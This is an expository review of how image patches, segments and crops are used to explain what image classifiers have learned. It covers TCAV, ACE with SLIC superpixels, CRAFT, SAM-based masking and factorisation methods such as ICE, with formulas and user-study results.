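# Image patches, segments and sub-sequences as explanations of what a model has learned

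## Whole examples, parts of examples and concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn the numbers they receive into new numbers, using a great many settings adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from those settings why one photograph counts as a cat and another does not. The field of explainable AI tries to give the reasons in a form people can follow, and one of its older approaches is to explain by example. Some methods show whole pictures, while others show only pieces cut from them.

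Suppose someone wants to know what a classifier has learned about cats and is shown two sets of images. The first is five cat photographs that the classifier scores highly. The second is five small squares, each showing a cat's ear. The photographs show whole cats and their surroundings, so the viewer has to guess which features might have raised the score, such as the whiskers, the tail, the fur or a sofa in the background. The squares narrow the guess to ears, but the viewer still can't tell whether the pointed outline, the fur or the pink skin inside matters, or whether a fox's ear would raise the score as much. The viewer also can't tell whether the classifier uses only ears or other features that aren't shown. Some viewers may not even recognise the ears without the rest of the head.

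The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) counts both rows as example-based explanations, which it defines as explanations given to a person as data samples or pieces of samples. A whole example is a complete input, here a full photograph. A part is any piece of an example that stands in for the whole, and a patch is a small rectangular part, like the ear squares.

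The five squares share a concept, which is something that many examples have in common, such as an ear or a striped texture. For trees, Poché and colleagues suggest trunk, branch and leaf. The word also applies to the inside of the network. When a picture goes in, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews some thirty methods intended to link notions from ordinary language ("eye", "bearded") with directions or regions in that space. So when researchers claim that a network has the concept of an ear, they claim that the activations for pictures with ears differ in some regular way from those for pictures without. That difference need not match what people mean by an ear.

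An alternative to showing parts is a heatmap, an overlay that marks how much each region of an input counts. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call it the most prevalent way of showing which regions matter. A heatmap has the advantage of keeping the whole picture in view, but it covers only one picture at a time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ask the reader to imagine heatmaps of two cats, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To judge how important ears were for the label "cat", the viewer would have to go through many heatmaps and form an impression. Five ear patches from five different cats at least suggest that ears matter for the label in general.

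### What a part settles and what it leaves open

Whole examples can leave it unclear which of their properties the model used. Poché and colleagues illustrate this with two objects that are both red and round. A person who sees them side by side may conclude that the colour matters when the model used the shape. Adding a hundred more red, round objects would not help. Only an object with one property but not the other could separate the two, and a collection of real photographs may contain few of those. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) gives a more realistic example. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so a person looking at natural photographs has a hard time telling whether a unit inside the network responds to the eyes or to the face around them.

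These two cases look alike, but cropping helps with only one of them. The eyes and the rest of the face occupy different places in the picture, so showing the eyes alone rules out the muzzle, provided that the piece shown is the one that mattered, which needs separate evidence. The ball's redness and roundness occupy the same place, so cutting the ball out of its photograph doesn't separate them. A part can show the viewer where to look, but not, by itself, what about that place made the difference.

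This remaining doubt matters for networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with stored patches. These networks display the stored patch next to the matching piece of the new image, and the viewer is supposed to see the resemblance. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, object that the pair of patches can be insufficient to explain the match, which may rest on hue, shape, texture, contrast or saturation. They show a pair that the network treats as similar because of texture, though people might expect the patches to be dissimilar. They therefore alter one characteristic at a time and record how much the similarity score changes, which gives viewers numerical information they could not get from looking at the patches.

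Cutting a part out of an image removes distracting alternatives, but it also removes contrast that could have helped the viewer rule alternatives out. In a user survey in *FaCT* (2025), participants rate whether each collection of images stands for a single concept, and a second picture under some of the images highlights the relevant region. In one sample collection from the instructions, the concept at first seems to be the colour black, but the highlight doesn't cover the entire black region, as it would if that were correct. The viewer can reject "black" only because the black areas outside the highlight are still visible, which they would not be if the patch were shown on its own.

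Computer-vision researchers had asked some years earlier, for other reasons, whether small pieces of a picture can carry what matters in the whole. Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, used patches as a middle ground between pixels, which hold too little information, and whole images, which require huge amounts of training data because every arrangement of objects needs its own representation. They alternated between grouping patches and training a classifier for each group, and kept patches that occur often yet differ from the rest of the visual world. Doersch, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *What Makes Paris Look Like Paris?*, first published in 2012, searched Google Street View for patches common in one city and rare in eleven others. For Paris, they found balconies, street signs and windows with railings. Twenty-two people then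 assigned single patches to Paris or Prague, and were right 78.5% of the time with the mined patches and 58.1% with random ones. In an earlier informal test, eleven people shown whole street scenes were right 79% of the time, but they had the somewhat different task of deciding whether each scene was Paris or not. The patches were meant to characterise cities rather than to show what a trained network uses, which is harder to establish.

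### Whole images as the starting point: TCAV

Poché and colleagues sort example-based methods by the relation between the example and the model. A similar example lies close to the input under study; an influential instance is a training item whose removal would change the model; a prototype represents a class or a dataset; and a concept abstracts what several samples share. Parts of examples appear mainly as prototypes and concepts. A concept that nobody has labelled has no name, so the easiest way to convey it is to show instances of it, which are often patches. Poché and colleagues point out that this assumes a few instances are enough for a person to grasp the concept, and they complain that very few user studies have tested this.

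A table in the survey lists the format in which each method presents its concepts. For TCAV the entry is "same as input", which means whole images. For ACE, which groups image pieces automatically, it is "segmented parts", irregular regions that follow visible boundaries, such as the outline of a wheel. For CRAFT, which obtains its concepts by factorising activations, it is "crops", rectangles cut from an image and resized to fit the model's input. The table doesn't show that a person supplies the images in TCAV to define the concept, while ACE and CRAFT output the pieces as proposed concepts. Wan and colleagues accordingly place TCAV among explanations that take the form of a number, and ACE among those that show exemplars (under "patch", although its pieces are segments).

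Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and much of the later work on parts reuses its techniques. In their standard example, the analyst tests whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both sets through the trained network, and records the activations $f_l(x)$ of each picture $x$ at some layer $l$. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on these activations to separate the striped set from the random set. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept vector $v_C^l$ for the concept $C$ is perpendicular to that surface and points towards the striped side.

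The next step is to take a zebra photograph and ask what would happen to the network's zebra score if its activations moved a very small distance along the concept vector. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that computes the score for class $k$ from the activations at layer $l$, which is simply the remainder of the network. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

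If the value is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score repeats the calculation for all $n_k$ pictures of the class, $x_1$ to $x_{n_k}$, and reports the fraction with a positive value. In the formula, the term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0\right]$$

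If the derivative is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Only the derivative's sign matters, so a photograph in which stripes raise the zebra score slightly counts as much as one in which they raise it a lot. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that also reflects the derivative's size.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector, so a vector may not represent a meaningful concept. The procedure therefore trains the concept vector many times (typically 500), each time against a different batch of random photographs, and uses a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. It drops concepts that fail. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test removed it.

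Kim and colleagues also built a case in which they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still performed well must have used the picture. For cabs, all four networks had relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. Fifty people saw heatmaps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Nobody tested how well people read TCAV scores, so the comparison is not quite even, but it does show that people can see which parts of an image a heatmap highlights and still not learn what mattered to the network, even when there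 are only two candidates.

To define the concept "caption" in that experiment, the researchers used pictures in which they had randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, in effect cutting the rest away. With ordinary photographs the red-and-round problem returns, this time for the linear classifier, because the concept vector will pick up whatever separates the two sets of photographs, whether or not the analyst had it in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector learned from photographs of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the photographs. They present this as a useful way to discover bias in the example images, and it is, but it also means that a concept defined by whole photographs may capture a good deal about the clothes in them.

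Two further limits led later researchers to use parts of examples. First, the score applies to entire inputs, so a high value for "striped" does not identify a region of the picture. *CE-FAM* (2025) makes this complaint, and Schwalbe observes more generally that it is hard to locate a concept when the only available labels apply to whole images. Second, somebody has to think of the concept first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, the paper that introduced ACE, point out that there are endless concepts one might ask about, and that people may fail to ask about the right ones. In specialist fields, predefined concepts can still be worth the effort. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) cites TCAV as its example of probing a trained model with such concepts, which might include necrosis or mitotic figures.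 Curating the labels takes effort, but clinicians get explanations that they can audit directly.

### Three requirements for a concept

A machine that proposes concepts needs some standard for a good one. Ghorbani and colleagues decline to define "concept" precisely, but they list three properties that a concept-based explanation should have, without claiming that the list is complete. The first, *meaningfulness*, means that an instance of the concept should mean something on its own, and that different people should attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel may well fail this test, whereas a group of pixels that contains a texture or an object part can pass. A whole photograph presumably fails too, because five people may find five different things in it. The second, *coherency*, means that instances of one concept should look like each other and unlike instances of other concepts, as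 patches of black and white stripes do. The third is *importance*. A concept is important for a class if its presence is necessary for predicting that class correctly.

A set of parts can be meaningful and coherent to a viewer without being important to the model. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of the police van. Nearly every photograph of one includes some asphalt, and pieces of asphalt look much alike, so they form a recognisable group. Yet the asphalt turns out not to be important for the label, while the lettering "Police" is. Someone who saw only the pieces of asphalt could not tell that they were unimportant to the model.

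The third requirement is also stricter than the measure ACE uses for it. ACE ranks its concepts by TCAV score, which indicates whether a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. Necessity depends on what happens when the concept is removed. Adding stripes to a zebra photograph might slightly raise its zebra score, but the classifier might still recognise the zebra by its mane and muzzle if the stripes were removed.

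## How an image is cut into parts

ACE can rank only the pieces it cuts out, so it may miss a concept that the cutting splits or merges with its surroundings. Cutting also affects what the network computes, because a classifier usually takes a full rectangle of a fixed size, and a piece of a photograph seldom has that form. Researchers have cut images along changes of colour, into random rectangles, along a fixed grid, and with masks from another network.

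### Superpixels

The segments in ACE are superpixels, which are regions of neighbouring pixels that look alike. ACE makes them with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an algorithm that Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) introduced in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. SLIC takes an image and the desired number of segments, $k$, and returns a map that assigns every pixel to one segment.

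SLIC starts by placing $k$ centres on a regular grid, spaced $S = \sqrt{N/k}$ pixels apart in an image of $N$ pixels. It moves each centre to the spot in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that no segment starts on an edge. It then assigns each pixel to the closest centre, comparing each centre only with pixels in a $2S$ by $2S$ window around it, which makes the method fast. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the assignment repeats. Ten rounds are enough for most images. At the end, SLIC attaches any stray pixels to a nearby segment.

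The distance that decides which centre is closest combines colour and position:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour between the pixel and the centre, $d_s$ is the distance between them in the image, and $m$ is a setting that the user can change. At the default of 10, a distance of one full grid step counts as much as a colour difference of 10 units. A higher $m$ gives compact segments, and a lower one gives irregular segments that follow the edges in the image more closely.

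Achanta and colleagues tested SLIC on 300 photographs in which people had marked the boundaries. With about 500 segments per photograph, 82% of the marked boundaries lay within two pixels of a segment's edge, and only one rival method did better, at 84%. Ghorbani and colleagues use far fewer segments. They cut each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch objects, object parts and textures. Fewer segments have less boundary between them, so the 82% figure probably doesn't apply here.

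The three levels also differ less than their labels suggest. In a picture of 300 by 300 pixels, the grid step is about 77 pixels for 15 segments, 42 for 50 and 34 for 80, so the two finer levels are fairly close in size. Even at the coarsest level, the average segment covers about 7% of the picture. A van that fills half the picture will be split across seven or eight segments, and only a small object is likely to stay in one.

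SLIC groups pixels only by colour and position, so it may put a black cat in the same segment as the dark sofa underneath it, or separate the black and white areas of one animal's coat. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that some segments will be meaningless or will contain several things at once. They considered networks that assign each pixel to a meaningful category, but these need more computation and most could not cut the same image at several resolutions. ACE instead relies on its later grouping step to discard segments that resemble no others.

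### Stretching and filling

ACE compares segments by running each one through the classifier separately and recording the activations. In their experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its input must be a full rectangle, so ACE fills the area around each segment with uniform grey and stretches the segment to the required size without keeping its proportions.

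A lamp post segment 20 pixels wide and 200 pixels high becomes fifteen times as wide but only one and a half times as high when it is stretched to 300 by 300 pixels. If the network recognises lamp posts partly by their slenderness, its activations for the stretched segment may have little to do with lamp posts. Stretching also removes information about size, so a pebble and a boulder can look the same. This is sometimes an advantage, as when ACE grouped two car windows as one concept although one was twice as big as the other. Ghorbani and colleagues report that stretching works fine in practice, but they warn that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportion.

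The grey causes a different problem. Ghorbani and colleagues set it to 117.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 because that is the default zero value for Inception-V3, but the network still processes a zero as input. Inception-V3 is a convolutional network, which means it slides small filters across the picture. A filter that straddles the border between segment and grey will respond to the contrast there, an edge that the photograph did not contain. Two thin slivers of unrelated objects might produce similar activations because both are thin slivers on grey.

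Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, object that many fill colours are not neutral and can bias the model's predictions. One alternative is to fill the surroundings with plausible image content, either by extending the nearby pixels or by using a generative network. They point out that this may restore what the cut was meant to hide, and that some of these models take a lot of computation to train. If the filling algorithm puts a car around an isolated wheel, for example, the analyst can no longer tell how the model responds to the wheel alone.

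### Random crops

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids filling by cutting rectangles. It takes images that the classifier assigned to a class, cuts random crops from them, resizes each crop to the input size and records its activations. These include images the classifier got wrong, because Fel and colleagues want to explain the model rather than how people labelled the data.

They prefer crops because developers now commonly train image models on them, so an enlarged piece of a photograph resembles the training data, unlike a cut-out on a grey background. A crop much smaller than any in the training data would still be unusual, and the argument does not apply to a network trained only on complete images, such as full X-rays. Grobrügge and colleagues note that crops must also still be resized. CRAFT's crops are square, so they keep their proportions when the network's input is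 square too, but they lose their original scale.

A drawback of rectangular crops is that they include background. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues found concepts that seem to stand for the engine, the blade, the operator's head, vegetation, jeans and the tree trunk. A crop that shows the blade will often show some of the trunk as well. CRAFT can still separate the two because it treats the activations of each crop as a sum of several concepts, whereas ACE puts each segment into a single group. But someone who looks at a row of crops with both blade and wood in them has to work out which of the two the row is supposed to illustrate.

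Sometimes the background helps explain a prediction, though. In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT identified the two most influential concepts as dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow. A method that kept only the named object from each training picture would have missed both.

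### Fixed grids

The simplest way to cut up a picture is with a grid, which many networks already contain. A vision transformer starts by dividing its input into square patches, and the activations in a layer of a convolutional network usually form a coarse grid, with one list of numbers for each position. The analyst can therefore send the whole picture through the network once and treat each cell as a part, without stretching or filling. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), an earlier method that Grobrügge and colleagues extend, works this way.

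The grid lines fall in the same places whatever the picture shows. If a picture is 224 pixels wide and high and the grid has seven cells in each direction, each cell measures 32 by 32 pixels. An eye 40 pixels across can't fit into any cell. Even an eye of 20 by 20 pixels, placed at random, would fall entirely within one cell only about 15% of the time. In the other cases a line cuts through it, and the viewer sees a corner of an eye next to some cheek. Grobrügge and colleagues find that the regions MCD displays tend to be blocky and ambiguous for this reason. Fel and colleagues complain that another method, which works on grids of activations, can treat grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as two different concepts.

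Upsampling can give patch-level maps finer outlines. *CFM* (2026) presents a vision model that describes each patch in terms of concepts. It computes how strongly each concept is active in each patch, then upsamples these values so that every pixel receives its own set. The resulting maps have much sharper boundaries, but the extra detail comes from the upsampling, since the original values describe whole patches. A crisp outline around an ear therefore does not show that the model itself separated the ear from the wall behind it.

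### Learned masks

In 2023 Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that divides a picture into objects and parts of objects. Meta trained it on masks that people had annotated. Its segments usually match something a person could name, which makes it an obvious replacement for SLIC.

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) applies SAM to one picture at a time. It calls each segment a concept, but its method doesn't look for anything that several pictures share. The method scores segments by masking some of them and recording the classifier's output. Suppose a picture consists of a dog and some grass. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 when both are masked, 0.70 when only the dog is visible, 0.05 when only the grass is visible, and 0.90 when both are visible. Revealing the dog raises the probability by 0.69 when the grass is masked and by 0.85 when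 the grass is visible, an average of 0.77. Revealing the grass raises it by 0.04 when the dog is masked and by 0.20 when the dog is visible, an average of 0.12. These averages, called Shapley values, are the segments' scores.

Each additional segment doubles the number of combinations, so Sun and colleagues sample combinations and replace the classifier with a small stand-in model trained separately for each picture. Using the stand-in instead of the original classifier cut the time for one picture from more than 24 hours to about four minutes.

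They then revealed the segments one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and tracked the probability of the right class. The area under the curve was 83.4% on ImageNet, against 76.6% for the best competing method, which used superpixels. When they removed segments instead, where a lower area is better, the lead was small, at 23.8% against 25.3%. Part of the advantage comes from the scoring rather than the masks. In a separate comparison that kept SAM's segments, replacing the stand-in with a simple linear model lowered the area for revealing segments from 81.8% to 78.1%.

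Six graduate students also chose the most understandable of eight explanations for each of 200 pictures, with three students judging each picture. At least two of the three agreed on 184 pictures, and on 137 of those they preferred the SAM-based explanation. The students clearly preferred the look of these explanations, but they did not have to show that they understood the classifier.

In this method the segments keep their original position and size, so they aren't stretched, but masking the other segments still leaves blank areas. Grobrügge and colleagues tried to solve that problem too with human-understandable multi-dimensional concept discovery (HU-MCD), which runs SAM on 400 images per class and keeps the finest set of masks that each cover at least 1% of the picture. It then computes activations for each segment using layer masking, from *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional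 Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022).

Layer masking sends both the picture and the mask through the network. After each layer it discards the values that depend only on the hidden area and passes on the rest. This approximates what the network would compute if its input had the segment's irregular shape, with no fill colour around it. The border is difficult because filters there cover both visible and hidden pixels. Discarding all the values they produce shrinks the segment with every layer, but keeping them lets the hidden area affect the result. So Balasubramanian and Feizi pad the border with averages of the neighbouring visible pixels.

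Grobrügge and colleagues found this padding unsuitable for SAM's masks, which follow an object's edge so closely that the padding would remove its shape. A car tyre, for example, could become a uniform surface. They therefore apply the mask after the first layer has processed the unmasked picture. The first filters in ResNet50, the network they studied, measure 7 by 7 pixels, so they reach only three pixels past the border. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the picture, they also trim its edge. Otherwise the background of a cat photograph would have a cat-shaped hole in it, and the network might recognise the cat from the hole. They acknowledge that the solution is imperfect.

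An online study with 41 participants compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD. Each question showed a picture with one region highlighted, along with five groups of pieces from the same class, and participants had to choose the group the region belonged to. They chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They rated 67% of HU-MCD's concepts as recognisable, compared with 46% of ACE's and 50% of MCD's. MCD did worst on the matching task, despite having slightly more recognisable concepts than ACE, because many of its concepts looked alike.

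HU-MCD also did better when Grobrügge and colleagues deleted or inserted concepts in order of importance and measured the classifier's accuracy, although MCD came close at some points. The three methods differ in how they group and score parts as well as how they cut them, so neither result isolates the effect of the masks. The study also covered only ten classes.

Masks that follow human annotations will produce parts that people can name, even if the classifier doesn't use those parts. If a network relies on a texture that runs across an animal and the ground it stands on, SAM will probably divide that texture at the animal's outline. SLIC's segments make less sense to people, but using them doesn't require assuming that the network divides the world into the same objects as people do. Sun and colleagues also found signs that SAM works less well on some kinds of images, and their explanations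 can't be better than its masks.

The latest version, *SAM 3* (2025), also from Meta, accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or an example image, and returns a mask for every matching object. An analyst could use it to collect hundreds of wheels without a grouping step. But the analyst would have to think of wheels first, which is the limitation of TCAV that Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to avoid.

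### How large a part should be

All these methods require choosing a size for the parts, even if only by setting the number of segments or the spacing of a grid. A small part can isolate one property, such as the texture of fur, but the viewer may not be able to tell what it shows. A larger part is easier to recognise but more likely to contain several things that could have mattered. Sun and colleagues describe the same trade-off for superpixels, where larger ones make explanations more readable but less accurate, and say the right size is often hard to determine. ACE cuts images at three sizes instead of one, so the viewer gets concepts of very different scope.

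Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, investigated how little of a picture people need to recognise an object. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), they repeatedly cropped a photograph of an object or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object. The last version before that point is a minimal recognisable image. They found that recognition drops abruptly there.

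Ullman and colleagues measured the fall in recognition as a recognition gap, the share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable crop minus the share who recognise the largest unrecognisable one. If 90% identify the object in one crop and 20% in the slightly reduced version, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 (± 0.05) for people and 0.14 (± 0.24) for the computer-vision models of the time, tested on the same crops. The researchers concluded that human vision depends on features and processes that those models did not use.

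The figure for people is more useful than the figure for models to anyone who wants to explain a model with parts. Trimming a part slightly can make it unrecognisable to most viewers who would have recognised it before, and an automatic method can't detect this unless someone tests its output on people. A small gap for a model is harder to interpret, because the model may have done well on the smaller crop or failed on both.

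The crops also came from a search for the point at which people fail, and a model may fail at a different point. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* discusses a follow-up in which researchers used an exhaustive automatic search to find crops at which a model's recognition breaks down. Some of these crops also met the definition of a minimal recognisable image. A fair comparison would test people and models each at their own limit. The numbers from 2016 apply to the models of that year, so an analyst can't use them to determine how small a part a current network needs.

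### A part alone and the same part in its picture

Better masks and better masking can remove the grey border and the distorted shape, but the part still lacks its surroundings, and a network may represent it differently without them. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so the receptive field, the area of the input that can affect a given activation, grows from layer to layer. In a photograph of a dog, the late-layer activations at the position of a piece of white fur may also reflect the muzzle and the legs. When the fur goes through the network alone, the muzzle and legs no longer affect these activations, which might then be closer to those for snow or a rug.

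This matters for ACE and CRAFT because they learn their concepts from isolated parts and then apply them to full photographs. ACE derives a concept vector from segments on grey and computes its TCAV score on full photographs. CRAFT expresses the activations of a full photograph in terms of concepts found in crops. Both assume that a direction in activation space means the same thing when the surroundings are restored. That may often be true, especially for textures, which look much the same with or without context. It is less certain for a part such as a dark round spot, which could be an eye, a button or a hole depending on what is around it.

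Layer masking does not restore a segment's missing context, because it is designed to compute the network's response to the segment alone. With a grid, by contrast, the whole image goes through the network, so the context is intact, but a cell's activations can depend on things outside the cell that the viewer never sees.

A classifier can be designed to avoid this difference. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes one that receives a picture as separately masked SAM segments. It encodes each segment, converts the result into concept scores and then class scores, and combines the class scores of all segments with learned weights. So the viewer sees the same segment that the network encoded. However, this does not help explain an existing classifier that learned from whole photographs. Encoding each segment separately may also lose information about how the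 parts fit together, such as whether the eyes are above the nose.

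## How parts are grouped into concepts

A set of 50 photographs yields thousands of parts, too many for anyone to look through, and a single part doesn't show what it has in common with the others. A program therefore has to group the parts into concepts. The methods below group parts by the activations they produce rather than by their pixels, so two parts that look different to a person can be grouped together if the network responds to them similarly.

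### Clusters of segments

ACE starts with 50 training photographs of one class and cuts them in three rounds into about 7,250 segments. It then records each segment's activations at one layer of Inception-V3, "mixed_8". Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and found this one the best compromise, since earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects. ACE measures the distance between two segments as the straight-line distance between their activations. Earlier research had found that, in the late layers of networks trained on ImageNet, this distance is a good measure of how similar two images look.

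An algorithm called k-means then sorts the segments into clusters. It works like SLIC, except that the centres lie among the activations and each moves to the average of its nearest segments. The analyst must choose the number of clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 for every class, although they suggest that a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city scene.

K-means assigns every segment to a cluster, including the meaningless ones, so ACE prunes the result. It keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. It then drops clusters that are too rare. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. The thresholds of 50 and 100 only make sense if ACE counts the segments before it trims each cluster to 40. These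 rules remove clusters such as a dozen similar pieces of grass from a single photograph of a police van, which reveal little about police vans in general.

ACE presents each remaining concept as three segments picked at random from the cluster, with the source photograph below each one. For the lionfish, one cluster contains spines and another contains skin texture. The photographs restore some of the context lost in cutting, so a viewer who can't identify a striped segment can see which part of the fish it came from.

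The clusters don't always match what a person would call a concept. In one class, ACE returned separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea surfaces. Ghorbani and colleagues don't know whether the network represents these differently or whether ACE should have merged them. K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, here 25, so if a class has fewer distinct kinds of segment, it has to split at least one of them. A few other clusters looked incoherent to people. The method may have made an error, or the network may treat things as similar that people don't. In the second case, discarding the cluster would mean discarding a true finding about the network.

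Pruning also makes it hard to know how much an explanation leaves out. If the network relies on something that appears in only three of the 50 photographs, ACE may well drop it, and the output will not show that anything is missing. Fel and colleagues raise this concern too, and also object that each segment can belong to only one cluster, so a segment that shows a wheel and part of a door has to count as one or the other.

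### From clusters to sums

A small example shows what goes wrong when a part contains two things. Suppose a layer has only three activations, and three crops from photographs of chain saws produce these values:

- a crop of a blade: (2, 0, 2)
- a crop of a tree trunk: (0, 4, 0)
- a crop of a blade cutting into a trunk: (2, 4, 2)

If k-means sorts these into two clusters, it groups the mixed crop with the trunk crop, because the mixed crop is $\sqrt{2^2 + 0^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$ from the trunk crop and 4 from the blade crop. The viewer sees one cluster with a blade and another with two crops of wood, one of which also contains a blade. The clusters don't show that the mixed crop's activations include everything in the blade crop's activations.

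The alternative is to describe each crop as a sum of concepts. With the concept vectors (1, 0, 1) for "blade" and (0, 2, 0) for "trunk", the blade crop is two units of blade, the trunk crop is two units of trunk, and the mixed crop is two units of each:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

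The matrix on the left, $A$, has one row of activations per crop. The next, $U$, gives the amount of each concept in each crop. The last, $W^\top$, has the concept vectors as its rows. The mixed crop now counts as an example of both concepts.

With real activations no exact solution exists, so a program looks for the $U$ and $W$ that come closest:

$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

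Non-negative matrix factorisation minimises half the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, under the condition that no entry may be negative. Concepts can therefore only be added. Without this condition, a crop could be represented as three units of trunk minus one unit of sky, and a negative amount of sky is hard to illustrate with a row of patches.

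K-means is a stricter version of the same idea, in which every row of $U$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It rebuilds both the trunk crop and the mixed crop as their average, (1, 4, 1), so the trunk crop gains a little blade that it doesn't contain and the mixed crop loses half of its blade. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) describes concept extraction in general as dictionary learning, which means finding a limited set of vectors that can be used to rebuild the activations. In this view, the methods differ mainly in what goes into $A$ and the constraints they place on $U$ and $W$.

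Factorisation can't always separate two things that appear together. If the blade crop is missing from the example, the concept vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0) still fit the other two crops perfectly, but so do (1, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 0). In the second pair, the first concept is "blade in wood" rather than "blade", and the data give no reason to prefer either pair, much as with the red, round objects. Cutting helps only if some crops show the blade without the wood.

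### Factorising the network's own grid

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced ACE's clusters with this kind of factorisation. Its method, ICE, also uses whole photographs instead of segments. It runs photographs of one class through the network and takes the grid of activations from a late layer, usually the last one before the network averages over all positions. Each cell of each photograph's grid becomes one row of $A$.

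ICE is called invertible because the analyst can go back from the concepts to a prediction. Multiplying $U$ by $W^\top$ gives rebuilt activations, which the remaining layers of the network can process. If the rebuilt activations lead to the same label and nearly the same score, the concepts have captured most of the information needed for the prediction. ACE can't be checked this way because it discards most of the segments and doesn't record how far the rest lie from their cluster's centre.

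Zhang and colleagues used this check to compare k-means, non-negative factorisation and principal component analysis (PCA) as ways of obtaining the concept vectors, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most and allows negative amounts. The tests covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes and photographs of 200 bird species. PCA stayed closest to the original network's predictions. Non-negative factorisation came close, though the gap widened as the number of concepts grew, and k-means did worst. Even with 30 or more concepts, using the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% for PCA and non-negative factorisation, so some explanations will be wrong about what the network would have predicted.

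The ranking changed when people had to interpret the concepts. The 157 participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, they were right 74% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. Non-negative factorisation clearly beat PCA in all three combinations of network and image collection tested, but its lead over k-means was statistically reliable in only one. So the case for factorisation over clustering depends more on how well it preserves the network's predictions than on how well people understand the result. The k-means condition also differed from ACE because it clustered grid cells instead of segments.

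ICE displays a concept as whole photographs with a highlighted region, which keeps the context in view. To choose the region, it rescales the amounts of the concept so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then highlights everything above 0.5. If it rescales each photograph separately, it will always highlight some region, even when the concept is barely present. ICE makes such misleading highlights less likely by showing photographs with high overall amounts of the concept.

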